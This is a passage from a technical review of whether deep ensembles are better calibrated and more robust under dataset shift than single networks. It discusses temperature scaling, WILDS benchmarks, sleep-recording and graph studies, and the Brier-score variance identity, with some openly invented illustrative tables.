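Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that, as a consequence, an ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member if the ensemble and its members all have a mean confidence equal to their accuracy. Both sides of the formula are then zero, so $g = -d$, which is zero or negative. An ensemble that improves on well-calibrated members must therefore be underconfident.

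In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) measured the effect on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, with networks trained on the full training set.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of them | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
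| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Averaging improved the calibration of the overconfident networks but made that of the scaled networks much worse. In the fourth row, the gain in accuracy accounts for 7.6 of the 13.2 points of ECE. The remaining 5.6 points or so would come from the drop in confidence, if the scaled networks were neither over- nor underconfident on average.

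The same thing can happen under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, ensembling these networks raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6% and improved NLL and Brier score, but worsened ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%. Fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions lowered the ensemble's ECE to 1.7%, though the single networks had no such correction in this comparison.

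Adding members to an ensemble can worsen its calibration. In a test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, using networks trained on 1,000 images, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432.

The lower confidence of ensembles helps under shift because most networks become more overconfident as the data change, and because members usually disagree more on shifted images, which increases $d$. But the benefit depends partly on the networks being overconfident to begin with, and a single network's confidence can be lowered too.

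### Giving both models the same calibration first

A fair comparison removes the difference in ID calibration before the data shift:

1. Choose a single network with the same ID accuracy as the ensemble.
2. Fit a temperature for the single network on held-out ordinary data.
3. Fit a separate temperature for the ensemble's averaged prediction on the same data.
4. Check that both are now about equally well calibrated on ordinary test data.
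5. Compare their ECE, NLL and Brier score on the shifted data without refitting anything.

The invented figures below continue the opening example of a single network and an ensemble, and show what each step changes. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | ID confidence | ID accuracy | ID overconfidence | OOD confidence | OOD accuracy | OOD overconfidence |
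|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95 | 92 | +3 | 90 | 78 | +12 |
| Single network, scaled | 92 | 92 | 0 | 87 | 78 | +9 |
| Larger single network, scaled | 94 | 94 | 0 | 89 | 81 | +8 |
| Ensemble | 94 | 94 | 0 | 86 | 81 | +5 |
| Ensemble of scaled members | 91 | 94 | −3 | 83 | 81 | +2 |

Comparing the first and fourth rows would give the ensemble a 7-point advantage under shift. Temperature scaling alone reduces that advantage to 4 points, and matching accuracy as well reduces it to 3. Only the remaining 3 points would be effective robustness in calibration.

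The ensemble of individually temperature-scaled members looks best calibrated under shift, at +2, but it is underconfident on ordinary images. This lower starting confidence offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes. The temperature must therefore be fitted to the ensemble as a whole.

In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Wu and Gales found that the best temperature for an ensemble was consistently lower than the best one for its members, as the derivation predicts. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, similarly found that temperature-scaling four wide ResNets separately on CIFAR-10 improved the networks' own calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A single temperature chosen for the ensemble's performance improved its calibration on images, text and tabular data, but could worsen it on a small dataset of molecular graphs. Both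 studies used only in-distribution test data.

### Studies that come close to this control

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran something close to steps 2 to 5 on eight tasks with natural shifts, including photographs from new locations, mammograms from new scanners and tissue slides with different staining. They trained six architectures from scratch for each task and fine-tuned several large pretrained networks. They then formed ensembles from random combinations of three trained models and applied temperature scaling either to each member or to the averaged prediction.

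Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every scaling method the team tried. This held even when the team fitted a temperature to in-distribution data for each single network and for the averaged prediction, which suggests that the ensembles' advantage is not just lower confidence that a single temperature could reproduce.

But the comparison doesn't satisfy step 1, because its baseline is the average member, which is less accurate than the ensemble. Some of the calibration gain may therefore come from the gain in accuracy. The ensembles also mix architectures, so the result may not apply to ensembles that use a single architecture. The sizes of the gains appear only in plots.

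The order of scaling and averaging had the effect shown in the invented table. Scaling the members first gave lower calibration error on shifted data, while scaling after averaging gave lower error on ID data in five of the eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend scaling first for anyone who expects shift. That is reasonable advice, but scaling first in a robustness test favours the ensemble, which gives up some ID calibration for better OOD calibration.

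Single networks can show the same tradeoff. When the team added a few unrelated texture photographs to the data used to fit the temperature, single networks became better calibrated under shift but often worse calibrated on ordinary images. Ensembles often became worse calibrated on both shifted and ordinary images. A likely reason is that averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence, and the photographs lowered it too far.

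Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, give exact numbers for a different kind of data. They trained two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, to recognise sleep stages in electrical recordings from mice. They then tested them on 50 recordings from five other groups of animals, which differed in genotype, laboratory or species. Their tables include a temperature-scaled single network, an ensemble of ten, and two cheaper methods:

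- **Stochastic weight averaging (SWA)** averages the weights from successive points of one training run, which gives a single network.
- **Variational gradient descent (VGD)** trains one network to tolerate random changes to its weights, and averages predictions over randomly changed copies.

The table shows macro F1, an accuracy-like score that gives each sleep stage equal weight, along with NLL and the Brier score multiplied by 100. OOD figures are averages over the five groups.

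| Design | Model | ID F1 | ID NLL | ID Brier | OOD F1 | OOD NLL | OOD Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network | 89.7 | 0.186 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 0.481 | 24.2 |
| U-Sleep | Single network, scaled | 89.7 | 0.185 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 0.460 | 23.9 |
| U-Sleep | SWA | 91.5 | 0.141 | 7.1 | 78.0 | 0.435 | 21.7 |
| U-Sleep | Ensemble of 10 | 91.7 | 0.142 | 7.0 | 82.1 | 0.299 | 16.2 |
| CNN-GRU | Single network | 90.5 | 0.161 | 8.1 | 77.1 | 0.423 | 21.5 |
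| CNN-GRU | Single network, scaled | 90.5 | 0.157 | 8.1 | 77.1 | 0.396 | 21.0 |
| CNN-GRU | SWA | 91.7 | 0.135 | 6.9 | 77.2 | 0.396 | 21.2 |
| CNN-GRU | VGD | 91.5 | 0.148 | 7.4 | 79.2 | 0.356 | 18.8 |
| CNN-GRU | Ensemble of 10 | 91.3 | 0.141 | 7.3 | 79.7 | 0.347 | 18.7 |

For U-Sleep, temperature scaling closed only 12% of the gap in OOD NLL between the single network and the ensemble, and for CNN-GRU it closed about a third. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that simple rescaling can't explain the ensemble's gains. But the ensemble was also more accurate on ordinary recordings, so the rest of the gap isn't necessarily a calibration effect.

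The SWA network is a better match for the ensemble. For U-Sleep, the two differ on ID data by at most 0.2 points of F1, 0.001 of NLL and 0.1 of Brier score. Under shift, the ensemble does much better, with an NLL of 0.299 against 0.435, and the reported 95% intervals don't overlap. The CNN-GRU ensemble also beats its SWA counterpart under shift, although it is slightly worse on ordinary recordings. These results are consistent with effective robustness and contrary to Abe and colleagues' results on images.

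This does not yet show that the ensemble is robust, because SWA may just do worse under shift than its ID scores predict. For CNN-GRU, SWA raised F1 by 1.2 points on ordinary recordings but by only 0.1 under shift. VGD, which also needs only one training run, nearly matched the CNN-GRU ensemble on every score in both settings, but did much worse than the ensemble for U-Sleep. Whether the ensemble appears robust therefore depends on which single model it is compared with.

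Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances, and found that neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration. Their ensembles are a weak test of averaging, though, because the encoder stays frozen and the members can differ only in the small classifier on top of it.

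### Whether the accuracy line can predict calibration

The accuracy line can't predict calibration error by itself, because calibration also depends on confidence. Temperature scaling changes a single network's ECE but not its accuracy, so networks at the same point on the line can have very different calibration. Training also affects calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks with softened labels and a penalty on overconfident predictions. Before any rescaling, these networks had half the ECE of normally trained ones under shift on two of the tasks, at similar accuracy.

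The line does supply half of the answer. For a model that lies on it, overconfidence under shift is

$$\text{conf}_{\text{OOD}} - \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b\bigr)$$

If an ensemble and a single network have equal ID accuracy and both lie on the line, the second term is the same for both, so any difference in average overconfidence must come from how far each model's confidence falls. In the invented table, the scaled larger network and the ensemble both go from 94% accuracy to 81%, but the network's confidence falls by 5 points and the ensemble's by 8. A baseline for calibration would need to predict the fall in confidence from the ID confidence and accuracy of many single models, much as Shi and colleagues predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies.

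It is unclear how well such a prediction would work, because the evidence on single models is mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the architectures with the best ID calibration were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted test sets. Abe and colleagues, however, found almost no trend in ECE. One difference is that the best-calibrated architectures can keep their rank under shift even when the values for those in the middle are scattered. Another is that the studies used different models, and recent architectures lose calibration more slowly under shift than older ones.

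ID calibration clearly failed to predict calibration under shift for Lehmann and colleagues' encoders. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average ECE of 0.023 on clean images, and general-purpose encoders had 0.024. Under moderately heavy cloud, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.25, respectively. Both groups consist of single models, so a gap this large can appear without ensembling, even though the same gap between an ensemble and a single network that started out equal would look like strong evidence for ensembling.

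*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that larger pretrained networks had lower ECE on shifted data after fine-tuning, with ECE falling almost linearly in the logarithm of the number of parameters. Accuracy on shifted data improved in the same way. A calibration test should therefore compare an ensemble of small fine-tuned networks with a larger fine-tuned network, as well as with a rescaled copy of one of the ensemble's members.

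## Ensembles on WILDS and on shifts without a linear trend

Abe and colleagues tested ensembles on photographs that were re-collected, drawn from another source or corrupted by an algorithm. The shifts in WILDS come from real uses of machine learning, such as running a tumour detector in a new hospital. Deep ensembles clearly beat single networks on several WILDS tasks. But there seems to be no published test of whether they do so by more than the linear trend between single models' in-distribution and shifted accuracy predicts, and on at least one task single models show no such trend.

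### Seven WILDS tasks and their scores

Koh and colleagues score many of the tasks by performance on rare classes or neglected groups instead of plain accuracy. The last column of the table gives the fit for single models from Miller and colleagues, who studied only three of these tasks.

| Task | What the model predicts | What changes at test time | Score | Line for single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
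| iWildCam | Animal species in a camera-trap photo, 182 classes | New cameras | Macro F1 | $R^2$ of 0.881 for pretrained networks, 0.536 for models trained from scratch |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image, 62 classes | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | $R^2$ of 0.984 |
| Camelyon17 | Whether a tissue patch contains tumour | New hospital | Accuracy | None |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells, 1,139 classes | New experimental batches | Accuracy | Not studied |
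| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from satellite images | New countries | Correlation with true wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse | Not studied |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mix of demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group | Not studied |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Not studied |

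Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, however rare. A class's F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of predictions of that class that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the class's examples that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.95 on deer. It finds 20% of the ocelots, and half of its ocelot predictions are right. The ocelot F1 is $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$, so the macro F1 over the two species is 0.62. If nearly all the photos show deer, accuracy is still high.

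FMoW is the best WILDS dataset for testing ensembles against a linear trend, because the linear fit is tight and one line fits both pretrained networks and those trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained networks need a separate line, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning (a penalty on large weights) also affects the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) warn in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that validation and test performance on iWildCam are only weakly correlated.

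### Ensembles against single networks on six tasks

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) has the fullest comparison. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues tested deep ensembles and a range of other averaging methods on every task in the table except Camelyon17, which they examined separately. They trained five or six copies of a network per task and left out a different copy for each ensemble, so most ensembles have five members and those for CivilComments have four. On every task but PovertyMap, the copies started from the same pretrained network and differed at first only in their final classification layers, which makes them less independent than the members of a standard deep ensemble.

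The table compares single networks with deep ensembles on shifted data. The ± values are 95% intervals. They probably understate the uncertainty for ensembles, because the ensembles share most of their members with one another.

| Task and score | Single network | Deep ensemble | Signed calibration error, single | Signed calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 0.280 ± 0.020 | 0.312 ± 0.007 | −0.140 | −0.015 |
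| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 31.0 ± 0.8% | 34.2 ± 0.3% | −0.526 | −0.271 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 8.3 ± 0.1% | 12.2 ± 0.0% | −0.262 | −0.061 |
| PovertyMap, worse correlation | 0.487 ± 0.074 | 0.520 ± 0.075 | −0.382 | −0.283 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 42.0 ± 2.1% | 41.9 ± 0.8% | −0.353 | −0.349 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 45.3 ± 1.0% | 45.3 ± 0.0% | −0.067 | −0.058 |

Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on the three image classification tasks. On PovertyMap, the ensemble scored 0.52, close to the 0.53 of the best entry on the public WILDS leaderboard. But scores vary so much with the choice of test countries that neither this gap nor the ensemble's lead over the single network means much.

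Ensembles brought almost no gain on the two text tasks, where the networks were fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members start close together and end up in the same low-error region. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image classifiers also started from a shared pretrained network and their ensembles did gain. The lack of gain on text may be specific to the DistilBERT architecture.

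The text results don't count against effective robustness. On Amazon, ensembling raised mean accuracy over all reviews by 0.4 points both on ordinary data (67.8% to 68.2%) and under shift (65.5% to 65.9%). Because the gain on ordinary data was so small, a linear trend between the two accuracies would predict only a small gain under shift.

### Less confident, which is not always better calibrated

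Seligmann and colleagues use a signed version of ECE, which drops the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr)$$

The bins' contributions add up to overall accuracy minus mean confidence, so negative values mean overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but in these experiments nearly all models were overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere, and sECE was close to ECE in size. (PovertyMap is a regression task, so its score instead compares the share of true values inside the predicted intervals with the share that should be there.)

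In the worst FMoW region, the single network had 31.0% accuracy and an sECE of −0.526, which implies a mean confidence of about 84%. The ensemble had 34.2% accuracy and a mean confidence of about 61%. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the 22-point drop in confidence, since accuracy rose by only 3 points.

Ensembling can lower confidence too much when the members are not very overconfident. One example on iWildCam uses networks with a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the weights are after training and averages predictions accordingly. These networks had an sECE of −0.052, and an ensemble of them had +0.046. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with SWAG, which samples weights from around the end of one training run, were already underconfident at +0.042, and ensembling them raised this to +0.099.

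The WILDS results also don't establish that ensembles keep their calibration better as the data shift. On RxRx1, the ensemble's ECE rose from 0.066 on in-distribution data to 0.071 under shift, while the single network's rose from 0.232 to 0.262. The ensemble deteriorated less, but it also started out far less overconfident, and the team did not use temperature scaling to equalize the starting points.

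*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) did include temperature scaling, on five WILDS tasks. A Laplace approximation for the last layer of one network was competitive with both temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on shifted data. The ensembles combined whatever pretrained models Koh and colleagues had published for each task, so they are not standard deep ensembles, but the result suggests that good calibration under these shifts doesn't require several networks.

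### How far the published numbers go towards a line test

Seligmann and colleagues fitted no baseline line, but they list many methods' accuracy on ordinary and shifted RxRx1 data, which is enough to fit a rough one. Ten of their configurations train only one network and reach at least 3% accuracy on ordinary data. A line fitted to these ten on the probit scale has a slope of about 0.86.

| Ensemble of | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the rough line |
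|---|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 15.6% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| Networks with dropout | 15.8% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| Networks with SWAG | 16.1% | 12.6% | 12.1% |

The ensembles are 0.2 to 0.5 points above the line, and the single-network methods scatter around it by up to about 0.3 points. The standard ensemble's 5.1-point gain on ordinary data therefore predicts almost all of its 3.9-point gain under shift. This agrees with what Abe and colleagues found on other images. The evidence is weak, though, because the best of the ten configurations has only 11.0% ID accuracy, so the line is extrapolated to the ensembles. Several of the ten are also methods that worked badly on this task.

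The same calculation isn't possible for iWildCam, where the published ID results for most ensembles seem to be wrong. The deep ensemble has 75.2% accuracy on both ID and shifted data, with nearly identical macro F1 and NLL, while its members' accuracy drops from 81.3% to 70.8%. Ensembles of SWAG networks have an NLL of 1.008 in the ID table, worse than the 0.987 of the individual networks. An ensemble's NLL can't be worse than its members' average, so these rows probably repeat the results on shifted data. Seligmann and colleagues remark that ensembles were less accurate than single networks on ID iWildCam images, but this seems to result from the error.

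A line would also be hard to fit to the single-network methods on iWildCam. Seven of them have ID accuracies between 81.0% and 81.9%, but their accuracies on new cameras range from 69.4% to 75.0%. This 5.6-point range is wider than the deep ensemble's 4.4-point gain. Rank-1 variational inference, which trains a single network and learns a distribution over a small set of its parameters, reached 75.0%, almost matching the ensemble's 75.2%. But its macro F1 was only 0.265, against 0.312 for the ensemble, so its high accuracy came from common species.

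The ID accuracies for FMoW are missing, so we can't tell whether the ensemble is more robust than its ID accuracy predicts. Suppose the single network has 60% ID accuracy and the line has a slope of 1. If the ensemble had 63.4% ID accuracy, its 34.2% accuracy in the worst region would be exactly on the line. If it had only 61%, the line would predict 31.9%, and the ensemble's effective robustness would be 2.3 points.

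### The test that WILDS still needs

To test whether ensembles are more robust on FMoW than their in-distribution accuracy predicts, one would need to fit a line to the accuracies of many single fine-tuned networks, including some at least as accurate in distribution as the ensembles.

One WILDS score is a model's lowest accuracy across several regions. Different models may do worst in different regions, so this score mixes real differences with chance. Fixing one region in advance, or plotting a separate line for each region, avoids this. WILDS scores iWildCam by macro F1, which is not a share of correct predictions, so the usual reasons for a straight line on the probit scale don't apply. A few rare species can also change macro F1 a lot, so iWildCam would need a second plot for accuracy.

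*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 500 models on three real-world tasks and found that ensembling improved their overall reliability score. This does not replace a test of effective robustness, because the score averages five properties, including ID accuracy, and an ensemble can improve it without any effective robustness.

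### Sleep recordings and graphs

Two studies from 2026 cover natural shifts outside WILDS. The first is the sleep-recording study by Sørensen and colleagues, in which the ensembles' advantage depended on the choice of single network for comparison. One reason is that macro F1 on ordinary recordings was a poor guide to macro F1 under shift, even for models that use no ensembling:

| Classifier | ID F1 | OOD F1 |
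|---|---|---|
| Spindle, an existing sleep-scoring method | 89.2 | 79.6 |
| U-Sleep, single network | 89.7 | 76.0 |
| Somnotate, an existing sleep-scoring method | 90.4 | 72.1 |
| CNN-GRU, single network | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| U-Sleep, SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble of SWA networks | 91.9 | 77.7 |

Spindle had the lowest score on ordinary recordings but almost matched the CNN-GRU ensemble under shift. It may have had an advantage there, because four of the five shifted groups come from the dataset its developers assembled. The ensemble of SWA networks beat the standard CNN-GRU ensemble on ordinary recordings but lost to it by 2 points under shift.

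Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a closer match for the U-Sleep ensemble than SWA. It adds noise to the training steps and averages predictions over versions of the network saved during one run. Its F1 equals the ensemble's on ordinary recordings and is 1.5 points lower under shift, with overlapping intervals. The ensemble's NLL is clearly better under shift (0.299 against 0.362), though it was also slightly better on ordinary recordings. So some of the ensemble's apparent robustness in F1 disappears when it is compared with a more closely matched method, but its advantage in NLL is harder to explain by performance on ordinary recordings.

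The second study, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026), found nearly the opposite. It tested ensembles of five graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as users or road sensors, by combining information from neighbouring items. On classic image benchmarks, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answer than a single network does, but on the graph classification tasks the improvement was below 1%. Accuracy on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, rose from 71.0% to 71.1%.

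The team built shifted test splits for two of the eight datasets. On those splits, the ensemble improved NLL by less than 3%, no more in relative terms than on unshifted data. This would happen if ensembles and single models followed the same linear trend, but the team did not fit one.

Graph ensembles gain little because their members hardly disagree. Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound on disagreement. Passing information between neighbours makes neighbouring predictions similar, and every member must fit the same labelled items. If members fit those labels exactly, the variance of their predictions, summed over all items, satisfies

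$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures roughness, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring predictions. The members' average roughness is at most $\rho$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest roughness of any predictions that fit the labels. The number $\lambda_U$ is smaller when some unlabelled items are poorly connected to labelled ones.

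Suppose three items are in a row and the outer two are labelled 0 and 1. If the middle prediction is $z$, roughness is $z^2 + (1-z)^2$, which is smallest at $z = 0.5$, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min} = 0.5$. The middle item has two neighbours, so $\lambda_U = 2$. If average roughness is at most 0.7, the variance of $z$ across members is at most $(0.7 - 0.5)/2 = 0.1$. For smoother networks, with a limit of 0.52, the variance is at most 0.01. The bound applies to predictions for individual items and doesn't describe training, so it is only a partial explanation.

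### When ordinary accuracy says little about shifted accuracy

Camelyon17 is the clearest case of a shift without a linear trend. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had between about 50% and 95% on slides from a new hospital, where 50% is chance level because the task has two classes. The spread remained after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relation between the two accuracies, and strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.

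Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using averages stored during training. Slides from the new hospital are stained differently, so the stored averages don't match them. When the team used averages from the test images instead, the gap between familiar and new hospitals disappeared, along with the large variation between runs. This fix needs a batch of unlabelled test images but no additional networks, so it would take less compute than addressing the same problem by ensembling networks that use the stored averages.

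Noise on CIFAR-10 breaks the line for a different reason. With Gaussian noise added independently to each pixel, Miller and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When they instead used noise with the same pattern of correlations as the images themselves, it rose to 0.93. Their Gaussian theory accounts for this, and an invented example shows how. Two classifiers separate two classes with one feature each. For the first, the class means are at ±1 and the spread is 0.5. For the second, they are at ±4 and the spread is 2. Both have an accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. Noise with a spread of 2, added to both features, gives

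$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2}}\right) \approx 69\%, \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}}\right) \approx 92\%$$

The two classifiers were equally accurate before the shift, but their accuracies differed by 23 points after it. Noise proportional to each feature's spread would have lowered both accuracies to 92%, and the classifiers would still lie on a common line.

How common such cases are depends on the data. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets. Ordinary and shifted accuracy tended to rise together, but the form of the relation depended heavily on the dataset, so a line fitted to one pair can't be relied on for another.

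The relation can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracy on the majority and minority groups within a dataset and found a curve that bent more when the training data contained stronger misleading correlations. CivilComments has this kind of shift, and average accuracy on it is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues found that dropout and Rank-1 variational inference had average accuracies of 91.8% and 91.7% but worst-group accuracies of 32.6% and 54.0%. The deep ensemble had an average accuracy of 91.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.9%.

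Teney and Oh's inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy are the most troublesome case, because choosing models by ID accuracy then discards the ones that are most accurate under the shift. Label noise can also break the linear trend, as in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

### What "more than predicted" can mean without a line

A curved relation is the easiest to handle. The baseline $\beta$ in the definition of effective robustness can be any function of ID accuracy, so a fitted curve can replace the line. This requires a testbed that includes single models as accurate as the ensemble, because extending a curve beyond the data is even riskier than extending a line.

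When shifted accuracy is widely scattered, the baseline can at best give a range. Suppose single networks with 95% ID accuracy on a task like Camelyon17 were spread evenly between 50% and 95% under shift. An ensemble at 85% would be 12.5 points above their average of 72.5%, but 22% of the single networks would still be more accurate. Both figures are worth reporting, because the 12.5-point gap alone would make the baseline look more precise than it is.

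Averaging can still help in that situation, because without labelled data from the new hospital nobody can tell in advance which training run will turn out well, and an ensemble reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. This is an advantage over a randomly chosen network, but it is evidence of effective robustness only if the ensemble also beats single models with the same ID accuracy.

Under an inverse trend, an ensemble can have positive effective robustness without being more accurate under shift than a single model. Suppose single models lose 1 point of shifted accuracy for each point of ID accuracy they gain, and one with 94% ID accuracy has 80% shifted accuracy. The trend then predicts 79% shifted accuracy for an ensemble with 95% ID accuracy. If the ensemble reaches 80%, its effective robustness is +1 point, although it only matches the single model under shift. A single model with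 90% ID accuracy would reach 84%.

In all these cases, ensembles can still be compared directly with single networks on the shifted data, with each method trained many times. Some of the single networks should match the ensemble's ID accuracy, and others should use the same total compute. Researchers should choose them all without looking at the shifted test labels, and apply any simple fix, such as recomputing normalisation averages, to both the ensemble's members and the single networks. If the ensemble still does better, the result holds for that shift and those competitors. It can't be expressed as points above a general trend, because there is no trend to measure from.

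## Why ensembles of one architecture stay near the line

Networks trained on the same data learn to give similar answers near that data, but nothing forces them to agree far from it. The usual argument for deep ensembles under dataset shift is therefore that their members should disagree more on unfamiliar images, and that averaging should help more there. Experiments support both expectations, but neither implies effective robustness, because the baseline line also predicts larger gains under shift for any model that is better on ordinary data. Ensembles are effectively robust only if disagreement improves their accuracy under shift beyond that prediction.

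### The gain from averaging equals the members' variance

Averaging improves the Brier score by exactly the variance of the members' predictions, the identity used earlier to compare probability scores. The derivation is short. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities of member $m$, $\|p_m\|^2$ the sum of their squares and $y$ the true class. Expanding the square in the Brier score gives

$$B(p_m) = \|p_m\|^2 - 2\,p_{m,y} + 1$$

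The ensemble's score has the same form, with the average $\bar p$ in place of $p_m$. Since $\bar p_y$ is the mean of the members' $p_{m,y}$, the true-class terms cancel when we subtract the ensemble's score from the members' average score. This leaves the average of $\|p_m\|^2$ minus $\|\bar p\|^2$, which is the members' variance summed over the classes. The main text of the paper by Abe and colleagues gives this identity with the sign reversed, which would make averaging harmful, but the last line of the derivation in their appendix has the correct sign. The variance doesn't depend on the true label, so we can calculate the gain from averaging on an image without knowing it.

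The table applies the identity to two invented images with two possible classes. It gives the probability of the true class.

| Image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Ensemble | Members' mean Brier score | Ensemble's Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Shifted | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The members disagree far more on the shifted image, and averaging reduces the Brier score by 16 times as much there. But the members' scores were also 16 times as high, so averaging removes 20% of the Brier score in both cases. Diversity does help under shift, but we would also see a larger gain on shifted images if the ensemble were simply a better model everywhere.

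### Diversity at a fixed level of uncertainty

Abe and colleagues asked whether shift makes members disagree for a reason of its own, or only because each member is less sure of its answer. They measured the uncertainty of a single prediction as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

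$$U(\bar p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Var}_m(p_{m,k}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)$$

On the shifted image above, the members' uncertainties are 0.32 and 0.48, which average 0.40. The variance adds 0.08, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.48.

If unfamiliar data caused extra disagreement among an ensemble's members, the variance of their predictions should be higher on a shifted image than on an ordinary one, even when the members are equally unsure about both on average. The team checked this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. For each ensemble, they fitted smooth curves for the expected variance at every level of average member uncertainty, one for ordinary images and one for shifted images. They then compared the areas under the two curves.

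Total diversity was higher on shifted data, as expected, but at a fixed level of member uncertainty it was nearly the same as on in-distribution data. For an ensemble of WideResNets tested on CINIC-10 and an ensemble of AlexNets tested on ImageNetV2, the areas under the curves of diversity against member uncertainty differed by about 1% between in-distribution and shifted data. Results were similar when diversity was measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and many of the differences were indistinguishable from chance in permutation tests.

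The exceptions were mostly among the synthetic corruptions. For example, an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks showed a sizeable increase in variance under the strongest Gaussian noise. Abe and colleagues give these cases less weight because they were inconsistent across models and datasets. That is reasonable, but Ovadia and colleagues found the ensembles' largest advantage under strong corruption, so the evidence is weakest for the shifts that matter most here.

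On the re-collected and re-sourced images, the rise in diversity came from a rise in the members' own uncertainty. A shifted image behaves much like a difficult ordinary image. The same paper includes a method that behaves differently, a Gaussian process, which computes a full probability distribution over possible functions. Fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5, it made predictions between −5 and 0 with much higher variance than those near the data, even at a fixed level of label noise. The test can therefore detect a model that responds to unfamiliarity itself, which the deep ensembles did not appear to do.

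Equal diversity at equal uncertainty also limits how much averaging can help. By the Brier identity, averaging lowers the score by the same amount on ordinary and shifted images when the members are equally unsure about them. A calibrated network has an expected Brier score of $U$, but networks are usually overconfident under shift, so their true score there is worse than $U$. The same reduction is therefore a smaller share of the score on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

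### The same images gain from averaging and from widening

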